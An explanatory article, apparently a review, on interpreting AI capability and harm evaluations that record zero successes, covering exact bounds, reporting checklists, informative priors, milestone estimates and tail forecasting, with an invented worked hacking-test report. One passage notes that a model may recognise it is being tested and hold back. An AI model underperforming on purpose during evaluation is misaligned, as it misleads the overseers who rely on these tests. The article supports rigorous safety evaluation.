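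Developers' own documents often omit the numbers needed to compute a bound. Kaur reviewed nine of them and found exact counts of both harmful outputs and prompts for only one result, the 4 in 328 from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card. None gave the correlation between responses. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest of the nine documents is from May 2025, so practice may have improved since. Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, which was not in the review, has the same problem. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism, but Google reports only that the rate of overtly harmful responses was "low", which could mean none or several hundred. If there were none, the bound would be 0.004%.

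Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that well-known negative results rest on too few trials, and Kaur's finding concerns whether readers can tell when this is the case.

### What the reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for the documents that developers publish with new models. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, in consultation with 23 experts, and expect it to extend easily to other fields such as cybersecurity. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion and still have run a poor test.

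Several items on the checklist apply directly to a zero-success result. A report should give the number of test items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should name the exact model version, describe any active safeguards, and explain how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's best performance. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, what evidence would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong, and whether the developer committed to this in advance.

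The last two requests are the most demanding. They require the developer to say beforehand what a score of 1 of 13 would mean, so that it can't see 0 of 13 and decide afterwards that this was the result that mattered.

Some details of a weapons test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers would seldom need to withhold the number of trials and successes.

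Government guidance is less settled. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft guide from the American standards agency and invited comments until the end of March. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In a companion report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

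If a model fails every question, the best-fitting estimate of its ability is minus infinity, and its record is as uninformative here as it is for clustered standard errors. The approach could still help if other models had solved some of the same questions. An evaluator could use their results to estimate how widely difficulty varies, then choose a correlation for the model that solved none. This would be a more systematic way of taking a correlation from stronger models.

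NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it closely could still have no guidance on what ten failures mean. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and evaluations of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, which include hacking tests such as Cooling Tower. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's guide and METR's protocol.

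Kaur's reporting template fills much of this gap. Its 22 fields are meant for tests of harmful output, but most also apply to capability tests. They cover the unit of analysis, the details of clustering, the exact number of trials and successes, the ordinary exact bound alongside the one that allows for correlation, and the result of a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have the ability but almost never report how often their test procedure succeeds against them.

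Some fields will be hard to fill in. One is for the rate at which the test would find harm in a model whose risk is acceptable, which Kaur concedes is harder to estimate than the rate for a dangerous model. A shorter form is enough for a simple capability test.

### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier examples starts again with a better test. It still wants to show that its model would break into a certain kind of server in fewer than 5% of attempts. Its report might look like this, with every entry invented:

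| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An amateur attacking the servers of small companies that have no active defenders |
| Model | The final checkpoint before release, with its refusals removed |
| Harness and budget | Standard hacking tools, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and feedback on each submitted flag |
| Tasks | 90 servers drawn at random from a larger pool, no two with the same software flaw |
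| Trials | 90, with one attempt at each server |
| Successes | 0 |
| Refusals and crashes | No refusals. Two attempts crashed, and the laboratory repeated both with twice the memory |
| Positive control | An expert who had not seen the solutions broke into 20 of the servers, chosen at random, and the scoring program recorded all 20 |
| Plan, fixed in advance | 90 trials with no successes allowed, using the exact one-sided 95% bound |
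| Upper bound | 3.3% if scoring is perfect, or 4.8% after allowing for uncertainty in the control |
| Chance of passing | 91% for a model with a 0.1% success rate, and 40% for one with a 1% rate |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Any success. With one, the bound would have been at least 5.2% |
| Earlier tests | One, on the previous checkpoint, which failed all 20 trials |

The 4.8% comes from dividing 4.0%, the 97.5% bound on recorded successes, by 0.832, the lower limit for a control that records 20 successes out of 20. This assumes that the model is no better at servers with faulty scoring than at the others.

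The laboratory could then conclude: "The model broke into none of 90 servers. Under the conditions listed, we are 95% confident (our method errs at most 5% of the time) that it would succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts at servers of this kind. We have not tested later checkpoints, defended networks or larger budgets." It might add that, at a success rate of 4.8%, an attacker who tried 20 different servers would have about a 63% chance of breaking into at least one.

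## Can other evidence reduce the number of trials?

The laboratory's last test needed 90 servers, each with a different flaw, to support a 5% threshold. A 0.1% threshold would take at least 2,995, and few laboratories could build that many. But evaluators usually know more about a model than how often it failed. They may know how earlier models performed, how reliably their test detects capable models, how far each attempt got, or how close the model came to giving a harmful answer. Any of this can replace some trials if the evaluator accepts an assumption that the trials alone would not have needed.

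### What the evaluator already believed

Unlike the uniform and Jeffreys priors, an informative prior describes what the evaluator knew before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to

*p*^(*a* − 1) (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

and whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A run of *n* failures multiplies this density by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). When *a* is 1, the 95% upper bound has a simple form:

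*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/(*b* + *n*))

This is the zero-success formula with *b* extra failures. Suppose the laboratory has tested similar models before and judges that this experience is equivalent to 19 failed trials. Its prior is then Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%. After 20 failed trials, the posterior is Beta(1, 39) and the upper bound is 7.4%, compared with 13.9% from the trials alone. The laboratory would need 40 failed trials instead of 59 to support its 5% threshold.

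Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use priors like this and base them on everything they know, instead of choosing a deliberately cautious prior. They point out that supposedly neutral priors give different upper bounds after zero events. For the 167 patients who had no serious reaction to a new contrast agent, the bounds from symmetric beta priors range from almost zero to 1.8%. All of these priors also put half their probability on risks above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent.

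Winkler and colleagues instead built a prior from two judgments. They judged that the new agent's expected risk was 0.15%, the known rate for the old agent, and that there was a 95% chance its risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits these judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, it gives an upper bound of 0.11%. Without the prior, reaching that bound would take about 2,700 reaction-free patients. When they kept the mean at 0.15% but varied the prior's weight from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, the bound never rose above 0.4%.

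However, that prior assumes more than the two judgments. Before any patient data, it implies about a 66% chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million. Neither judgment included a risk that low. The 66% comes from the shape of the beta distribution, and it partly explains why the bound is so low.

The case for candour over caution also rests partly on using the posterior mean as the false-positive rate instead of an upper bound. For the newborn with the positive metabolic test, Winkler and colleagues' prior gave a 5.3% chance of the disorder, and a uniform prior would have given 4.9%. Nearly all of the gap between these figures and the rule of three's came from using the mean, which is good advice for anyone calculating an expected harm, whatever their prior.

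A developer can choose a favourable prior. With Beta(1, 59), for example, the upper bound is below 5% before the model has attempted anything. Even a prior chosen in good faith removes the guarantee against false clearance. Under the laboratory's 40-trial plan, a model with a success rate of exactly 5% would pass 12.9% of the time.

The contrast agent also had a predecessor with a well-measured risk, and there was no particular reason to expect the new agent to be riskier. But developers build each new AI model to be more capable than the last, so a prior based on older models is likely to be too reassuring. For example, a prior based on the zero successes AISI recorded early on in expert-level hacking tasks would have been badly out of date within a year.

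A method from software reliability, conservative Bayesian inference, requires less of the evaluator. Instead of a whole distribution, the evaluator states a single belief, such as an 80% chance that the success rate is at most 0.1%. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. That prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% exactly at the threshold, because of all the models that ought to fail the test, one at the threshold is the most likely to produce a clean record. If θ is the stated belief and ε the low rate it refers to, the probability that the model is at or above *p*₀ after *n* failures is at most

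(1 − θ)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ]

These are the numbers of failures that bring this probability down to 5% for a 5% threshold:

| Initial belief that the rate is at most 0.1% | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 87 |
| 50% | 59 |
| 80% | 31 |
| 90% | 15 |

An evaluator who starts at 50% saves no trials over the exact method, and one who starts at 95% needs none, so the method doesn't stop a developer from choosing a convenient starting belief. But it does remove hidden assumptions such as the 66% above, and a regulator who disagrees with the developer's number can substitute another and see how many more trials it requires.

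### Tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones

An evaluator can also try to learn more from each trial. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds that a model is dangerous. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a test procedure succeeds in drawing out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the same probability if the model's risk is acceptable. When *n* independent runs of the procedure all fail, the likelihood ratio is

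[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable would now put the chance of danger at 10%. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds. If prompts from a fixed set draw out harm 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to provide as much evidence.

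What matters is the gap between the two rates:

| Procedure | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Failed runs | Odds of danger divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3 |
| Expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 3 | 729 |
| Campaign that works on almost any model | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |

If the two rates were equal, a failure would provide no evidence, however often the procedure worked on dangerous models. Kaur therefore criticises reports that give only an attack success rate.

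The rates in these examples are illustrative, as Kaur says, and do not come from any published procedure. Real rates have to be measured on reference models, and a small number of runs leaves them very uncertain. If an evaluator runs the campaign five times as a positive control on a model known to have the ability, and every run succeeds, the results show only that *q*₁ is at least 54.9%. If five campaigns against an acceptable model all fail, *q*₀ could still be as high as 45.1%. With these limits, one failed campaign against the new model divides the odds by 1.2 instead of nine.

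To support the rates of 90% and 10%, each at 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 29 successes in 29 campaigns against the dangerous reference and 29 failures in 29 against the acceptable one. The evaluator would therefore run 58 campaigns before running one on the new model. This could still be worthwhile, because the same reference runs can be reused for many later models, provided that the procedure works equally well on them. But Kaur warns that if the new model can tell it is being tested and holds back, while the reference model did not, the measured *q*₁ will make the new model's failures look more informative than they are.

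Even with better estimates, the ratio would compare only two kinds of model. After three failed campaigns, the odds that the model has *q*₁ = 0.9 have fallen by a factor of 729, but the exact upper bound on the campaign's success rate is still 63%. If half of all campaigns succeeded against a model, three in a row would still fail 12.5% of the time. An evaluator who wants to rule out such intermediate models, as well as models like the dangerous reference, still has to count trials.

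### Multiplying the steps of a task

Kaur also shows that no rescoring or regrouping of the same results can add evidence to them. Another way to learn more from a limited budget is to observe more of each task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a long task into steps that the model must complete in order. The evaluator starts the model at the beginning of each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes that step. The product of these rates is the estimate for the whole task:

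P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose that breaking into a server takes two steps, finding a flaw and then exploiting it, and that the model succeeds at each 5% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A laboratory that ran the whole task 100 times would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If it ran each step 100 times, it would expect about five successes at each and could multiply the two estimated rates. The total effort might be similar, because each run covers only part of the task, but the variance of the estimated whole-task rate would be about 9.6 times lower.

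The saving can be much larger when the model fails every step. On a four-step task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues put an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task, using a uniform prior for each step and 97.5% confidence. An evaluator would need nearly 10,000 failed attempts at the whole task to get the same bound at that confidence level, instead of 40 failed attempts at single steps.

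Multiplying the steps' success rates is correct only if each rate is measured with the model in the state it would be in when it reached that step. Suppose that in 5% of attempts the model happens to start with a good plan and completes both steps, and that in the other 95% it fails at both. An evaluator who starts the model afresh at each step will measure 5% for each and multiply them to get 0.25%. The true success rate is 5%, which is 20 times higher, because a model that has just completed the first step always completes the second.

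Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that limiting the average success rate at each step is not enough. The limit has to hold after every possible history of the attempt, which testing from prepared starting points does not check. If all four steps of "Implement paper" depended on one shared cause, the 40 failures would support a 97.5% upper bound of 8.8%, the same as 40 failures at the complete task. The rest of the reduction, from one in 11 to one in 2,700, comes from the assumption about how the steps are related.

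An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by starting each step from a run in which the model completed the previous one. But if the model has never completed a step, there is no such run to continue from.

The chance of eventual success also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 8.8% of the time, a rate that the 40 failures do not rule out at 97.5% confidence, and the attacker can make 100 attempts at single steps. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task is less than 0.6%. If the attacker keeps each completed step, it is about 98%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an attacker can make while the chance of completion stays below 1%. The limit is 185 if a failure erases all progress and 10 if it erases none. An intruder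 who has gained access to one machine can often keep it while trying to reach the next, so 10 may be closer to the truth for hacking.

### How did the step methods do when tested?

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone estimates with the results of complete runs. They used ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes do, such as debugging a script and using its output in a calculation. For each task, they made 100 complete runs and 100 runs of each step, starting the later steps from the model's own successful runs.

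The method did well when a complete run counted as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate answer in the prescribed order. For nine of the ten tasks, the observed success rate was inside the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate. When any run that reached the right final answer counted as a success, the observed rate was above the interval for seven tasks and inside it for the other three. Two of the seven were only slightly above it, which chance could explain because there were only 100 complete runs per task, but others were far above it.

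Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to routes that the milestones leave out. A model may solve the clues of a crossword, or fix the errors in a large program, in any of several orders. The milestone method counts only one route, so it tends to underestimate the success rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. The researchers chose tasks with a strong natural order, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the bias to be worse in more complicated work.

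They also tested Phuong and colleagues' method for tasks that a model cannot do even in steps, expert best-of-*N*. At each point, the model produces *N* possible continuations, and the evaluator ranks them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert then goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number *i*, the estimated probability of that move is

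1 / [*i*(*i* + 1)]

and the product over all the moves is the estimate for the task. Picking the first continuation counts as one chance in two, the second as one in six and the third as one in 12.

The formula penalises long tasks even when they are easy. If the model's first suggestion is right at all eight steps of a task, the estimate is ½ multiplied by itself eight times, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues obtained 0.4% on a trivial eight-step task, in which the model only had to keep doubling a number. GPT-3.5 completed it 96% of the time. Here are four of their ten tasks:

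| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-*N* | Complete runs with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% | 3% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% | 96% |

The top row is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities because its success rate is low. The milestone method put the upper limit on that rate at 0.3%, but the model reached the right answer in three of 100 complete runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of three or more correct answers in 100 runs would be less than 0.4%. This result comes from one task and a weak model, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is when successes are rare. The other nine tasks all had success rates of 25% or more, so the study provides limited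 evidence about the low rates for which evaluators would most like to use these methods.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that best-of-*N* estimates are too unreliable for safety decisions. They still consider the method useful for bringing out rare behaviour, because expert guidance can show what a model is able to produce with help. A success found that way is evidence of ability even though the accompanying estimate is unreliable.

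### Forecasting from graded answers

An answer to a dangerous question is either harmful or harmless, but the probability of a harmful answer can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than they tested.

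A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time can still have an elicitation probability above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but 74% got at least one over the 10,000 samples.

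If an evaluator knows the exact words of a harmful answer, there is no need for sampling, because the model computes a probability for every word it might write. Jones and colleagues turn each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and look at the share of prompts, *S*, that score above each value of ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores the relation is often close to a straight line:

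log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts become ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, it will shrink by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 (a probability of 0.2%) for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 (1.7%) for one in 100,000. The best prompt in the laboratory's test would work about once in 10,000 tries, but the best of 100,000 would work about once in 60.

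Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. They also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average, although many of the probabilities were tiny.

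The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the error that would falsely reassure a developer. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one particular sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

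Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and report that these estimates can predict the worst-case harm on prompts outside the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

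Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. Their example is a prompt type that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, and that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in ordinary use would contain about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts are unrelated to its scores on that type, a line fitted to the common prompts cannot predict the scores on the rare ones. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that they did not study changes in the kind of prompt, and that real attackers adapt to the model.

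The method is also hard to apply to a test like the laboratory's. The laboratory can't calculate the probability of breaking into a server from the model's word probabilities, because there are too many ways to succeed and each takes thousands of steps. It would have to estimate the probability from repeated attempts. If all of them fail, every estimated probability is zero, the score is minus infinity, and there is no line to fit. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by sampling, they took 100 answers per prompt, and raised this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced a harmful answer. Forecasting is therefore better suited to predicting whether a model will say something harmful than whether it can carry out a long attack.

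### Modelled estimates and counted bounds

The 8.8% figure for the 40 failures is a confidence bound from counted trials. It limits how often the method would clear a model whose true rate is above the bound, whatever that rate is. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the figure of one in 2,700 for the same failures is a credible bound, a point on a posterior distribution, which doesn't provide that limit.

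Counted trials also depend on assumptions, such as independence and correct scoring, but the evaluator can do a good deal to make them true by restoring the server after each attempt, drawing tasks at random and running a positive control. It is much harder to ensure that a tail stays straight beyond the data, or that a model approaches the third step of an attack as it would after completing the first two. The evaluator can check such assumptions directly only by running the large test the estimate was meant to replace. Jones and colleagues knew how accurate their forecasts for 90,000 prompts were because they had measured all 90,000.

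Modelled estimates are still useful for deciding how to allocate a limited number of trials. If milestone rates give an estimate that a model would complete an attack 8% of the time, a laboratory with a 5% threshold has good reason to delay release or run more full attempts, especially since the milestone method tends to underestimate. An estimate of 0.1% is weaker support for release, because it may be too low for the same reason.

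A report can give both kinds of figure as long as it keeps them separate. After its original 20 failures, the laboratory could give an upper bound of 13.9% from the trials alone, and one of 7.4% for readers who agree that its earlier experience counts as another 19 failures.
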